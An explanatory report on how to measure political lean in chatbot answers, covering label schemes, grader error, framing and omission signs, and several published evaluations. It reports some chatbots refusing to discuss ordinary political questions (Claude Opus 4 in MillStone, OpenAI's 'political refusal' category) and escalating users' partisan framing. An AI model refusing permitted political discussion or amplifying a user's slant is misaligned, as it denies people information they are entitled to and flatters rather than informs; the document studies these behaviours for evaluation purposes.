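Rozado's report shows what can go wrong with the label "centrist". It compared 20 chatbot models, six base models and two models that Rozado had deliberately trained to lean left or right, using four methods:

1. Rozado collected 1,000 two-word phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 typical of Republicans, such as "illegal immigrants". The score for each model was the distance between its use of these phrases and the Democrats' use, minus its distance from the Republicans' use. A negative score meant that the model wrote more like a Democrat.
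2. Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, and GPT-4o mini labelled them left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
3. Each model wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists, and GPT-4o mini labelled the tone towards each person as negative, neutral or positive.
4. Each model took three political quizzes, including the Political Compass Test, ten times each.

Rozado put the four results on a common scale and averaged them. The chatbots leaned left on all four methods, though to different degrees. The base models leaned slightly left on the first three but scored near the centre on the quizzes. Rozado suggests this was because base models often answer quiz questions incoherently, which adds noise.

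The phrase count has the best outside support. When Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets, the results correlated at 0.80 with media bias ratings from the organisation AllSides. The combined ranking is less certain because, as Rozado says, a different mix of methods might have produced a different order.

To average the labels on policy recommendations, Rozado converted them to −1 for left, 0 for centrist and +1 for right. GPT-4o mini had only these three labels, so it had to label anything that was neither left nor right "centrist". A score of 0 could therefore represent a compromise between the parties, a list of both parties' proposals, a technical suggestion that neither party would dispute, or incoherent text from a base model.

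The compromise is the most misleading of these. "Keep the death penalty, but only for terrorism and mass murder" is a policy that both abolitionists and people who want the death penalty for all murders would object to. A chatbot that always proposed such compromises would be promoting a political programme, even though its net lean was zero. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), also argues that moderate opinions are political positions.

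The label "centrist" describes what an answer recommends, so a grader needs to find a recommendation before using it. "No clear lean" can apply even when an answer recommends nothing. To measure whether a chatbot pushes its users towards the middle, an evaluator has to count centrist recommendations separately.

### Why two labels are too few

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 30 lean left, 20 lean right and 50 have no clear lean. The net lean is 10 points to the left. If the grader must choose left or right and labels, on average, 65% of those 50 as left, this adds 32.5 answers to the left and 17.5 to the right, for totals of 62.5 and 37.5. The net lean rises to 25 points to the left, although the chatbot's answers are the same.

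In general, if L and R are the percentages of answers that really lean left and right, N is the percentage that do neither, and p is the share of those that the grader sends to the left, then:

reported net lean = (L − R) + N × (2p − 1)

In the example, the reported lean is 10 + 50 × 0.3 = 25, or 25 points to the left. A grader who labeled only 35% of the unclear answers as left-leaning would report 10 − 15 = −5, or five points to the right. Two graders could therefore agree on every partisan answer and still disagree about the direction of the chatbot's lean.

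The distortion is largest for the most balanced chatbots. If three answers lean left, two lean right and 95 show no clear lean, the true net lean is one point. The grader who sends 65% of those 95 answers to the left would report 29.5 points, more than for the chatbot with 50 one-sided answers. A company that made its model more balanced could get a worse score.

This problem could easily arise, because graders do not always put balanced text in the middle. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), for example, three language models on average placed a deliberately balanced text left of centre. A grader with that tendency and only two labels to choose from would probably mark most balanced answers as left-leaning.

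With a third label, graders no longer have to guess between left and right when the lean is unclear, but they must decide how much evidence of a lean is enough. If the standard is too low, they will label an answer partisan because of one poorly chosen adjective, and if it is too high, they will put lopsided answers in the middle category. Hurried graders can also put every difficult case there. Evaluators should therefore report the size of the middle category and publish examples of borderline answers.

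### What ends up in the middle category

In the Swedish study, label 3 covers any text that is "descriptive, explanatory, unclear, or roughly balanced". Most of the texts from ChatGPT's model received this label on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with nine proposals for Grok. These figures don't show how often ChatGPT argued both sides and how often it only described the proposal.

An answer can show no clear lean because it presents each side's case with similar care, or because it states a plain fact that needs no second side, such as the year a country abolished the death penalty. Evaluators should record which kind each answer is. Otherwise, a test full of factual questions could produce a high share of answers with no clear lean without testing whether the chatbot treats disputed questions fairly. A factual answer can also lean, for instance by citing a true but unrepresentative figure,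 so evaluators should still check factual answers for lean.

Refusals need their own label because a chatbot that declines to discuss the death penalty has not given either side's case. If it declines more often on some topics than on others, the pattern may be a bias. When *MillStone* asked for a stance, Claude Opus 4 refused in 76.7% of trials on American socialism and 74.4% on reparations for slavery. It was the only one of nine models to refuse often. Its refusals stopped when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones, so a refusal rate applies only to a particular form of request. In the Swedish writing tasks, refusals made up 0.9% of all texts.

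In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to measure a model's refusals to answer separately from its political lean. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability and the difficulty of each question together. They gave 105 political statements to GPT-3.5, a small Llama model, and versions of both that they had trained to be liberal or conservative, and asked how far each model agreed. Another language model sorted the free-text replies into four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

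The first stage estimated how likely a model is to avoid a stance on a given statement. In its standard form, the formula is:

P(avoids a stance) = e^(α(θ − β)) / (1 + e^(α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid a stance, β is the level of that tendency at which a model avoids this statement half the time, and α is how sharply the statement separates evasive models from outspoken ones. If α is 1 and θ is two units above β, the model has an 88% chance of avoiding the statement. The second stage ignored the avoided statements and estimated the model's left-right position from the rest.

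GPT-3.5 avoided a stance 92.55% of the time and the small Llama model 55.02%, while the liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 almost always took one. In an ordinary run, GPT-3.5 therefore took a stance on only about eight of the 105 statements, and only those could be used to estimate its lean. A forced-choice test would have made it appear to have opinions on the other 97 or so.

Wachter and colleagues went beyond their evidence when they concluded that such models are much less biased than earlier studies had claimed. None of their five labels fit a balanced reply, so a careful account of both sides was probably labelled "prefer not to answer", as outright refusals were. A model can also describe one side more favourably without taking a stance. Separating the two stages is still useful, although the models are now old. The researchers also point out that a middle option such as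 "maybe" is a poor substitute for an explicit option not to answer, because people who choose it can mean different things.

Vague answers are harder to classify than refusals. "The death penalty is a complex issue on which people disagree" favours neither side, but it does not help someone who wants to understand the dispute. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) therefore gives each answer two scores. A language model rates the answer from 1 (strongly left-wing) to 5 (strongly right-wing) by comparing it with one left-wing and one right-wing sample answer. It also rates helpfulness from 0 to 2, so that a model in training cannot get the top score with shallow or noncommittal answers.

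The helpfulness score requires a "genuine evaluative conclusion", but the standards of Goldfarb and colleagues require an answer to a "should" question to present the sides without steering the user towards one. An answer that sets out both cases fully and stops there would lose points for helpfulness but meet Goldfarb and colleagues' standards. People can reasonably disagree about which behaviour is better, so an evaluator should score helpfulness and lean separately.

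Some answers lean left on one subject and right on another. For example, a chatbot might recommend higher taxes on the rich and much stricter border controls. The two positions may cancel out on a left-right scale, but the answer is not balanced on either subject. It is best to label each subject separately. If that is not practical, "mixed" is more accurate than "no clear lean".

Finally, a grader may be unsure how to classify an answer. Judging it may require a fact the grader does not know, or a phrase may seem partisan to one reader and ordinary to another. This uncertainty comes more from the grading than from the answer, and a better-informed grader might resolve it. Uncertain cases therefore need a label that marks them for another review.

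### Forum AI's two-step scheme

The study by Goldfarb and colleagues for the evaluation company Forum AI is the most detailed recent attempt to turn these distinctions into written rules. Its experts come from intelligence analysis, foreign policy, journalism, law, economics and academia, and the company has a bipartisan advisory board. Senior experts reviewed real chatbot answers and explained their judgments in interviews. A small internal group turned these explanations into written standards and revised them until outside experts could apply them consistently. The company then used the experts' labels to adjust an automated grader without changing the standards.

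The paper defines a neutral answer as one that presents information "without framing that implicitly favors particular political positions". Graders judge the answer together with the user's request, because the same text can be neutral in reply to one request and biased in reply to another. A flowchart first identifies the type of request and then leads to the standard for that type:

- If the user asks for an argument for one side, writing it is neutral, and refusing to engage with that side is a failure.
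- If the question contains a false premise or an insult, the answer should correct it without overcorrecting.
- If the user asks what should happen, the answer should present the sides in a balanced way without steering.
- If the answer appeals to "nuance", the subject must really be complex. An answer cannot use the word as cover for a one-sided case.

Other rules cover purely factual questions and prohibit false equivalence, where an answer treats a weak claim as equal to a well-supported one. An answer either achieves "approximate neutrality" or fails. A failed answer is then classified by its partisan lean, in American terms only: left, right or none/other.

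Because the scheme assigns a direction only to answers that have already failed, "none/other" is much narrower than "no clear lean". The scheme does not record a slight lean that is too weak to make an answer fail. However, a centrist recommendation in reply to a "should" question fails for steering and can go into "none/other", whereas Rozado's scheme would have given it a zero.

Two experts independently labelled about 160 answers in the final test, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The two experts' agreement on neutrality, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For the lean of the roughly 100 answers that failed on neutrality, alpha was 0.65, slightly below the minimum of 0.67 that the researchers had set. Alpha for lean had been 0.68 in an earlier set of about 60 answers. With samples this small, the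 true figure for lean could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.8.

Agreement on lean was probably lower because political direction is harder to judge, even for experts with a flowchart. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that three labels are harder to agree on than two. This is not very convincing, since they report an alpha of 0.83 in the same paper for a task with six labels, identifying the type of source that a chatbot had cited.

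The researchers compared the automated grader's labels with the experts' final labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1. For the label "left", for example, F1 is high only if the experts agree with most of the grader's "left" labels and the grader finds most of the answers that the experts labeled left. The grader scored 0.86 on neutrality. On lean, it scored 0.79 when common labels counted for more and 0.73 when all three labels counted equally. It gave the same direction as the experts for 78% of the answers, so it got about 22 of 99 wrong.

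According to the paper, the grader did best on explicit left and right leans and "only slightly" worse on none/other. The weighted average of 0.79 and the unweighted average of 0.73 suggest a larger gap. At least one label must have scored 0.79 or more to produce that weighted average, so the other two can have averaged at most about 0.70. If none/other was the weakest, it scored about 0.70 at most, and lower still if left and right both did well. The grader is therefore least reliable on none/other answers, where a wrong label means reporting a lean that the experts did not find.

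Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a much larger audit using this approach, in which almost a quarter of 12,542 answers from four chatbots failed on neutrality. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. Random grading errors would tend to even out these ratios, so they are unlikely to explain the imbalance, but a consistent bias in the grader could.

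The ratio of left to right failures does not show how often a chatbot leans. If a chatbot fails 17 times in 1,000 answers, 16 times to the left and once to the right, its net lean is 1.5 percentage points. If it fails 340 times in 1,000, 320 to the left and 20 to the right, the ratio is the same but the net lean is 30 percentage points. The announcement gives a single failure rate for all four chatbots together, so readers cannot calculate the net lean of any one of them.

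The reported failure rate may be too high. In the test of the automated grader, about 60% of the answers were failures, because the researchers had deliberately included extra examples of rare labels. The grader was right about 85% of the time on average across neutral and failing answers. If it is equally accurate on ordinary answers, and 130 out of 1,000 really fail, it would catch about 110 of these and wrongly fail about 130 of the other 870. The audit would report about 240 failures, almost a quarter of all answers, and more than half of them would be false alarms. Ordinary neutral answers may be easier to recognise than those in the test, in which case the problem would be smaller. Forum AI could check this by having experts label a random sample from the audit.

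Failures in opposite directions can cancel out. In the audit, Forum AI gave each chatbot the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with both, so it failed once to the right and once to the left, for a net lean of zero. Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without endorsing either, so their net lean was also zero. An evaluator has to publish the share of answers under each label as well as the net figure to distinguish ChatGPT's behaviour from Claude's and Gemini's.

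### How "both sides" can hide a lean

The independent replication of the *Post*'s test shows how much a middle category can obscure. GPT-5.5 gave both sides in 81.1% of the final set of 95 answers. The replicator then had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, grade the same answers more strictly.

The first stricter test was whether an answer preferred one side's arguments or failed to give the other side's real consideration. By this standard, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, but only 21.1% failed to present the right's arguments properly. So most of its answers explained the right's case but treated the left's as stronger.

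This test has a weakness when the question is slanted. One of the *Post*'s questions asked whether the government should decide what classes colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". Few conservatives would say they oppose academic freedom, so an answer that defends it may be politically moderate and still count as left. The replicator therefore added a second test of the answer's overall position, based on the amount and quality of the evidence, the framing, the hedges, the concessions and any final recommendation. On this test, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of centre. Most of these were only moderately left, and 10.5% of all answers were solidly left.

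These percentages correspond to 77 answers that gave both sides and 64 that were left of centre. Even if the 64 included all 15 left-only answers, the other 49 must have come almost entirely from the answers labelled "both". Well over half of the answers that seemed balanced therefore leaned left under the stricter test.

Graders who tend to place balanced text left of centre could have produced some of this result. But the same graders rated 81.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers even-handed and only 15.8% left of centre, none of them solidly left. If the graders had moved all balanced text to the left, Claude's answers should have moved too. The difference between the two models is therefore more trustworthy than either model's exact figure. The stricter test also showed a small lean in Claude's answers, which the *Post* had labelled as giving both sides every time.

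It is a mistake to treat "both sides" as the right answer to every question. In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Andrew Hall argues that a chatbot should present the strongest case for each side when an issue is really in dispute, but should be decisive when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one conclusion. Hall found that some chatbots were so committed to covering every side that users might not learn what was going on. Evaluators encourage this if they reward every answer that shows no clear lean. They should use the "no clear lean" label only to describe an answer's lean, and score accuracy and usefulness separately.

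### A rule for choosing the label

A grader can avoid most of these problems by reading the question and answer together and taking the following steps in order. The evaluator should write down the standard of evidence before grading begins.

1. If the chatbot refuses to answer, label it a refusal and note which side or topic the request concerned.
2. If the user asked for one side's case and the chatbot wrote it, do not count the argument as a lean. Record that the chatbot did as asked, and compare the result with its answer to the matching request from the other side.
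3. Label the answer left or right if it recommends that side's policy, gives only that side's case on a disputed question, or clearly treats that side better. The grader must be able to point to the passage or the missing argument and explain which side benefits. For a doubtful phrase, it helps to swap the sides or delete the phrase and see whether the impression changes. The chatbot's reputation and the grader's own view of the policy do not count as evidence.
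4. If the answer recommends a compromise, label it a centrist position. If it leans left on one subject and right on another, label the subjects separately or call the answer mixed.
5. If the grader has looked for these signs and found none, or only trivial ones, label the answer "no clear lean" and note whether it was balanced, factual or vague.
6. Abstain if the decision depends on a fact that the grader cannot check, if the issue does not fit the left-right axis, or if graders still disagree after comparing their reasons.

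A correct statement of fact can agree with one party's position without showing a lean. If a chatbot reports a well-established finding that one party disputes, the grader should check whether the chatbot reports it accurately and applies the same standard of evidence to both parties' claims.

Evaluators should keep abstentions visible in the result. Suppose graders label 30 of 100 answers left, 20 right and 40 as having no clear lean, and abstain on the 10 they can't label with confidence. The net lean is 10 points to the left, but it would be zero if all 10 of those answers really leaned right, and 20 points to the left if they all leaned left. Publishing that range beside the net figure shows readers how much the abstentions could change it.

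## Signs of lean inside a single answer: omission, framing and wording

When a chatbot states an opinion, a grader can easily point to the passage that justifies a label. The other signs of lean come from choices every writer has to make, such as which arguments to include, which to put first and what to call the people involved. The grader therefore needs a rule for when such a choice favours a side.

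### Two accurate answers with opposite leans

Suppose a user asks whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. Here are two invented replies:

- "Courts have sentenced innocent people to death, and an execution is final. Opponents point out that poor defendants often have weaker lawyers. Supporters claim that executions deter murder, but researchers have not settled whether they do."
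- "An executed murderer can never kill again. Supporters point out that some victims' families see an execution as justice. Opponents claim that courts may execute an innocent person, but condemned prisoners can appeal for years."

The first answer leans left and the second leans right, even though every sentence in both is accurate, neither recommends a policy, and each mentions both sides. Each answer puts the favoured side first, gives it two arguments and presents its case with the verb "point out". The other side gets one argument, which is introduced with "claim" and immediately rebutted in a clause beginning with "but". Counting that clause, 30 of the 36 words in the first answer support abolition, and 26 of the 35 in the second support the death penalty.

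Changing "claim" to "point out" would remove one sign of lean from each answer. The larger fault is that the first answer would still have nothing about victims' families, and the second would still have nothing about poor defendants.

### A catalogue of techniques

Researchers described most of these signs in news reporting before anyone looked for them in chatbots. In 1993 the communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of an event and making them prominent. In 2013 Recasens and colleagues distinguished framing bias, the use of one-sided words, from epistemological bias, which affects how certain a claim sounds. In 2024 Bang and colleagues made a similar distinction for language models, between what a model writes and how it writes it. According to *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026), they had models write news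 headlines, then compared which frames, people and organisations the headlines mentioned and how favourable the tone was.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, by Long Phan, Devin Kim and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley, builds on this work. It lists 38 techniques in seven categories and states whom each one favours when a writer applies it to only one side. The table gives the main signs under six of these categories, with invented examples. The last row comes from OpenAI's evaluation, because the paper's list covers only covert bias.

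| Sign (category) | Favours the left | Favours the right | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission (information selection) | An answer on gun laws covers shooting deaths but not self-defence | It covers self-defence but not shooting deaths | The side that the missing material would weaken |
| Unequal space (framing and emphasis) | Four sentences for a higher minimum wage, one against | Four against, one for | The side with more space |
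| Order and burying (framing and emphasis) | An answer on tax cuts opens with lost revenue and mentions growth mid-paragraph | It opens with growth and mentions lost revenue mid-paragraph | The side whose point is easier to find |
| Loaded label (framing and emphasis) | "Undocumented immigrants" | "Illegal aliens" | The side that prefers the term |
| Verb of attribution (linguistic manipulation) | "The union noted that pay is low. Employers claimed that jobs would go." | "The union claimed that pay is low. Employers noted that jobs would go." | The side that "noted" |
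| Hedging (linguistic manipulation) | "Immigration raises growth and may arguably lower some wages." | "Immigration lowers some wages and may arguably raise growth." | The side whose point has no qualifier |
| Presupposition (linguistic manipulation) | "The failed tax cuts expire next year." | "The failed welfare scheme expires next year." | The side that already believes the assumption |
| Hidden agent (agency and causality) | "Windows were smashed during the protest." | "A protester was shot during the march." | Whoever did it and goes unnamed |
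| Choice of sources (sourcing and authority) | An answer on policing cites only civil-rights lawyers | It cites only police unions | The side that the sources support |
| Straw man (rhetorical deflection) | "Gun owners want no rules at all." | "Gun-control supporters want to seize every gun." | Opponents of the misrepresented side |
| Opinion as the model's own | "I think the state should never execute anyone." | "I think some murderers deserve to die." | The side that holds the opinion |

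The seventh category, epistemic double standards, covers stricter scrutiny of one side's claims, which usually shows only when a grader compares two answers.

Each of these rules identifies a side in the dispute, but the grader must then work out whether that side is left or right. This is simple for the minimum wage but difficult for trade tariffs, which both parties have supported at different times.

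With a list of 38 techniques, a determined grader can find at least one in almost any text. Phan, Kim and colleagues describe the catalogue as a guide for explaining bias and warn against treating it as a checklist. The techniques also overlap. The phrase "critics claim" contains both a verb that casts doubt and an unnamed source, so a grader who counts techniques would record two faults, even though a reader would notice only one. It is safer to count each passage once and to search just as hard for signs that favour the other side.

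### Signs that need care

The order of arguments is harder to interpret than it appears in the table. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan treat the first argument in an answer as the most prominent, but Phan, Kim and colleagues point out that "but" and "however" favour whatever comes after them. "The policy cut crime, but it cost a fortune" is less favourable to the policy than "The policy cost a fortune, but it cut crime". A model can also open with an argument and then reject it, so a grader should check for this. Because one side has to come first, the order in a single answer means little, but a model that puts the left first in 80 of 100 answers shows a pattern worth reporting.

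A hedge may be correct. The evidence on whether executions deter murder is disputed, so an answer that flatly said they do would mislead its readers. Hedging is a sign of lean only if the answer qualifies one side's claims more than the evidence requires, or the other side's less, so the grader has to know the evidence to judge it. Similarly, "claimed" is a fair verb for a statement that nobody has substantiated.

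Some disputes have no label that both sides accept. "Pro-life" and "anti-abortion", for example, describe the same people, but each term pleases only one side. A writer can use each side's own name for itself or describe the positions in a few more words. A grader should therefore look for answers that name the two sides inconsistently, such as by using one side's own name for itself and a hostile name for its opponents.

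A chatbot can express an opinion without using the first person. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan told eight models not to write in the first person, then had a language model pick out the "editorial" sentences, which commit to a judgment or recommendation. These sentences still made up 10% (Grok 4) to 23% (Qwen3.7-Plus) of the words. A grader who searches only for "I think" and "in my view" would miss them.

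Some signs are also more likely than others to appear by accident. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models descriptions of a military action, then swapped the names of the aggressor and the victim. A model might write "security operation" for one country and "invasion" for the other. Some of the countries were fictional, so there was no reason for a model to favour them. Differences in loaded wording and blame arose mainly with real countries in conflict or tension, but differences in the depth of the arguments were common even with fictional ones. The study concerns countries rather than parties, but if the same holds for left and right, a grader should give more weight to a loaded word than to a slightly less developed argument for one side.

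### Omission and the list of what was missing

A grader can find loaded words by reading the answer, but to detect an omission, they also need a list of what the answer could have contained.

Experts can write the list. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used ArgKP, a dataset from 2020 with 28 disputed topics. Crowd workers had written short arguments on each topic, and a professional debater then condensed the main considerations into at most seven key points per side. The version they used has 243 key points, 127 for the proposals and 116 against. The death penalty has five on each side:

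| For abolition | Against abolition |
|---|---|
| Killing by the state is wrong in principle | The penalty helps victims and their families |
| The penalty harms the disenfranchised | It is acceptable for severe crimes |
| It is irreversible | It is proportional |
| It wastes resources | It prevents crimes |
| It does not deter crime | It saves the state money |

A language model then checked every answer against the list and marked each key point as asserted, raised only to be dismissed, or absent. Its marks matched those of two human annotators (kappa 0.90 and 0.89) slightly better than the annotators matched each other (0.85). Dismissals were the hardest to judge, and the two annotators agreed on only 78% of the cases the model had marked as dismissed.

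The first invented answer above asserts two of the five points for abolition, that the penalty is irreversible and that it harms the disenfranchised. It asserts none of the five points against and dismisses one of them, that the penalty prevents crimes. The second answer asserts two of the five points against abolition and none of those for it, and it dismisses the worry about irreversible mistakes. Both answers assert 20% of the full list, so their total coverage is the same, and a grader can detect the lean only by counting each side separately.

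Some choices in the list are debatable. "Acceptable for severe crimes" and "proportional" are nearly the same argument. If the debater had merged them, an answer arguing that the punishment fits the crime would cover one point in four, where it might now cover two in five. Splitting one side's case into more points can change the score without any change in the answer. The list also includes the claims that the death penalty wastes money and that it saves money, which can't both be true in the same country. An answer that leaves out the false one omits nothing its readers need, although how much space a weak claim deserves depends on the neutral point.

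Another method is to ask the public. OP-Bench, a test described in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), has 60 questions and sorts people into groups with similar opinions on each. An answer covers a group if the group's average rating reaches a set threshold, and its score is the share of groups it covers:

score = groups covered / all groups

An answer that covers four of six groups scores 0.67. Every group counts equally, so leaving out the view of half the population lowers the score no more than leaving out the view of a small minority. PluralEval takes its opinions from real crowd discussions and groups similar ones together (*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, 2026). This reduces any single expert's influence on the list of opinions, but people who don't join such discussions have no say in it.

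*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators check who proposed the views, who judged them defensible and how the judges handled disagreement. It also advises testing automated graders against people, especially on perspectives the grader may not know well. Such testing matters a great deal for omission, because a chatbot and a grader trained on similar text may lack the same argument, in which case the chatbot would leave it out and the grader would not flag the omission.

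Language models can draft a list of possible omissions. In *NewsLens* (Bose, 2026), one model reads a news article as a progressive and another reads it as a conservative. Each records what the article leaves out, without seeing the other's notes. A further step sorts the omissions by whether they appear in the progressive reading, the conservative reading or both. Bose tried this on only 15 articles and found no significant differences between left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. That sample is too small to show whether the method works, so people from both sides should check any list made this way.

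An answer can cover most of the viewpoints on a good list and still not be even-handed. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding that answers covering more viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality.

### How length limits produce innocent omissions

Short answers have room for fewer arguments. In Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's tests, answers of up to 100 words asserted an average of 25% to 33% of the key points, depending on the model. Answers of 300 to 500 words asserted 42% to 50%. Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model exceeded 58.4%.

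Differences between models can also come from length alone. With the 1,000-word limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 8.7 percentage points more of the list than Grok 4, but its answers averaged 881 words, compared with 280 for Grok. The researchers attributed most of the gap to length, because models that wrote the same amount covered similar shares of the list.

A short answer can be one-sided by chance. Suppose a model picks three of the ten death-penalty arguments at random. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 20 come entirely from one side, so one answer in six would present only one side's case. Half of those would lean left and half right. An evaluator who saw only one such answer could easily conclude that the model was biased.

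Repeating a question helps to show whether an answer omits arguments because of a lean or because of a word limit. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan asked each question five times at each of several word limits. They called an argument "core" for a model if it appeared in at least three of the five answers at every limit from 50 to 200 words. Between 13% and 22% of the key points met this standard. If nearly all the core arguments on a topic belong to one side, the word limit alone doesn't explain why the model drops the other side's arguments first, because the limit applies equally to both sides.

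The researchers also measured how much space each argument received:

share of the answer = (words for this argument alone + its part of any shared words) / all words in the answer

In "uniforms reduce bullying and improve focus", the words "reduce bullying" belong only to the argument about bullying, and "improve focus" only to the argument about focus. The method splits the shared word "uniforms" equally between them, so each argument gets 2.5 words, or 2.5% of a 100-word answer. It ignores connecting words such as "and".

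By these measures, all eight models gave more prominence to left-wing arguments on economic topics and to libertarian arguments on social ones. The result was least clear for Grok 4, because its economic lean was small enough to be within the variation between runs and its coverage score was slightly below the baseline, which is the score a model would get if it treated every argument alike. The average model opened with a left-wing argument in 57% of answers on economic topics and with a libertarian one in 62.5% of answers on social topics. Models also rejected right-wing openings more often than left-wing ones (5.4% versus 2.4%).

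The economic result is the better evidence of a left lean, because libertarian arguments can support either party in the United States. They can be used to defend both legal cannabis and gun ownership, for example. However, only nine of the 28 topics were economic. The prompts also included the same style instructions as *The Washington Post*'s test. The replication linked those instructions to GPT-5.5's one-sided answers, so they may account for some of the lean here too.

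### Speeches left out of parliamentary summaries

When a chatbot summarises a document, the document itself supplies the list of points to check for omissions. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) measured omission this way in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, using summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. The debates contained 1,242 speeches by members of seven party groups. Five models wrote the summaries: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

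A standard score that compares the meaning of two texts is not enough to detect omissions. The researchers showed this with an invented debate about office spending, in which John wants more doughnuts, Paul thinks they are a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. A summary that left out Ringo scored 0.71, while a fair paraphrase of all three views scored 0.62.

The researchers therefore scored each speaker separately. Another model, Qwen3, read only the summary and reconstructed what each person had said. The researchers then compared each reconstruction with the original speech, measuring recall and precision. Recall measures how much of the speech the summary kept, so low recall indicates omission. Precision measures how much of what the summary attributes to the speaker is supported by the speech, so low precision indicates misrepresentation. Three human experts checked a sample of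 the reconstructions and judged 96% of them correct.

Much of the omission depended on a speaker's place in the debate, not on politics. Most models favoured speakers at the beginning or end, and the two small models often ignored those in the middle entirely. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not correct this, but summarising each speech first and then combining the summaries reduced the problem.

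After allowing for speaking order, the researchers found that speakers from left-of-centre parties did better in both Claude models' summaries. The same pattern appeared in Phi-4's summaries, but only with the speech-by-speech method, because its ordinary summaries left out too many people to show any difference between parties. The advantage, especially in the Claude summaries, was in recall. The summaries included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said, but there was no comparable sign that they distorted what the others had said. A reader could have checked every sentence against the record, found no errors, and still learned more of the left's case.

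This is some of the clearest evidence of omission, since the speeches contain everything the models could have included. It does not show why the models favoured the left. Left-of-centre speakers may, for instance, have made more concrete proposals, which are easier to summarise than general remarks. The abstract reports better outcomes for left-of-centre parties "across all models and experiments", but the detailed results identify the pattern only for the Claude models and Phi-4.

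*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) found little lean in news summaries. The study had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 political reports from centrist outlets, then measured whether each summary was closer to left-wing or right-wing coverage of the same event. Most were about equally close to both. Gemini's summaries were slightly closer to right-wing coverage than the other models' were, but the gap between Gemini and GPT was only 0.005 on the similarity scale.

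The two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues began with centrist reports in which journalists had already decided what to include, so the models had less opportunity to drop one side. They also compared whole texts, and the doughnut example shows that this kind of score can change very little when a summary leaves out a speaker. Their study is good evidence against a large shift in news summaries but only weak evidence against small omissions.

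### OpenAI's evaluation of single answers

In October 2025 OpenAI published an evaluation that combines several of these signs into one score. It has about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, drawn from US party platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five wordings: charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative. In the charged liberal prompt on immigration, the user asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die. In the neutral version, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, and in the charged conservative version, the user describes an invasion and asks why the country doesn't send in the military.

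A version of GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

- User invalidation: the answer dismisses the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: the answer adopts the user's political framing and makes it stronger.
- Personal political expression: the model presents a political opinion as its own.
- Asymmetric coverage: the answer emphasises one legitimate view or leaves out others, although the user did not ask for one side.
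- Political refusal: the model declines a political question without a valid reason.

The grader combined these into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, its older models, and about 30% less bias in the two GPT-5 versions. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and worse on charged ones. The most common faults were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation, while invalidation and refusals were rare.

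Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero. The rubric is strict, and a grader told to look for five kinds of bias will find traces in good answers. It is therefore more realistic to compare a model's score with the reference score than with zero. If the reference answers scored 0.05, for example, a fall from 0.107 to 0.075 would cut the model's score by 30%, but it would cut the avoidable bias, meaning the excess over the reference score, by more than half.

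Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This could mean that the models go along with liberal users more readily, or that OpenAI's liberal prompts were more provocative, since it is difficult to write equally charged prompts for both sides.

The overall score measures the amount of bias but not its direction. An evaluator could work out the direction by combining the kind of bias with the slant of the prompt. Escalating a liberal user's anger favours the left, and dismissing or refusing a liberal user favours the right. The directions are reversed for conservative users. Personal opinions and asymmetric coverage need a separate label, because a model can volunteer a left-wing opinion to anyone.

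OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers had nothing to do with politics. If 0.5% of all answers concerned elections, roughly the share that Anthropic reported for Claude conversations, and all the biased answers were among those, up to 2% of election answers could be biased without exceeding OpenAI's figure.

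OpenAI tested its own models with its own grader and left out answers that depend on web search. Its published scores stop at GPT-5, so they do not apply to later models such as GPT-5.5. However, the November 2026 audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project points to one of the same weaknesses, a slant in emphasis, which is closest to what OpenAI calls asymmetric coverage.

OpenAI's grader also assesses each answer separately, so it can detect that a critique of one religion is full of caveats, but not that the same model criticises another religion without any. The Center for AI Safety team designed its benchmark of paired prompts to find this kind of difference.

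## Signs that appear only by comparison: selective refusal and unequal burdens of proof

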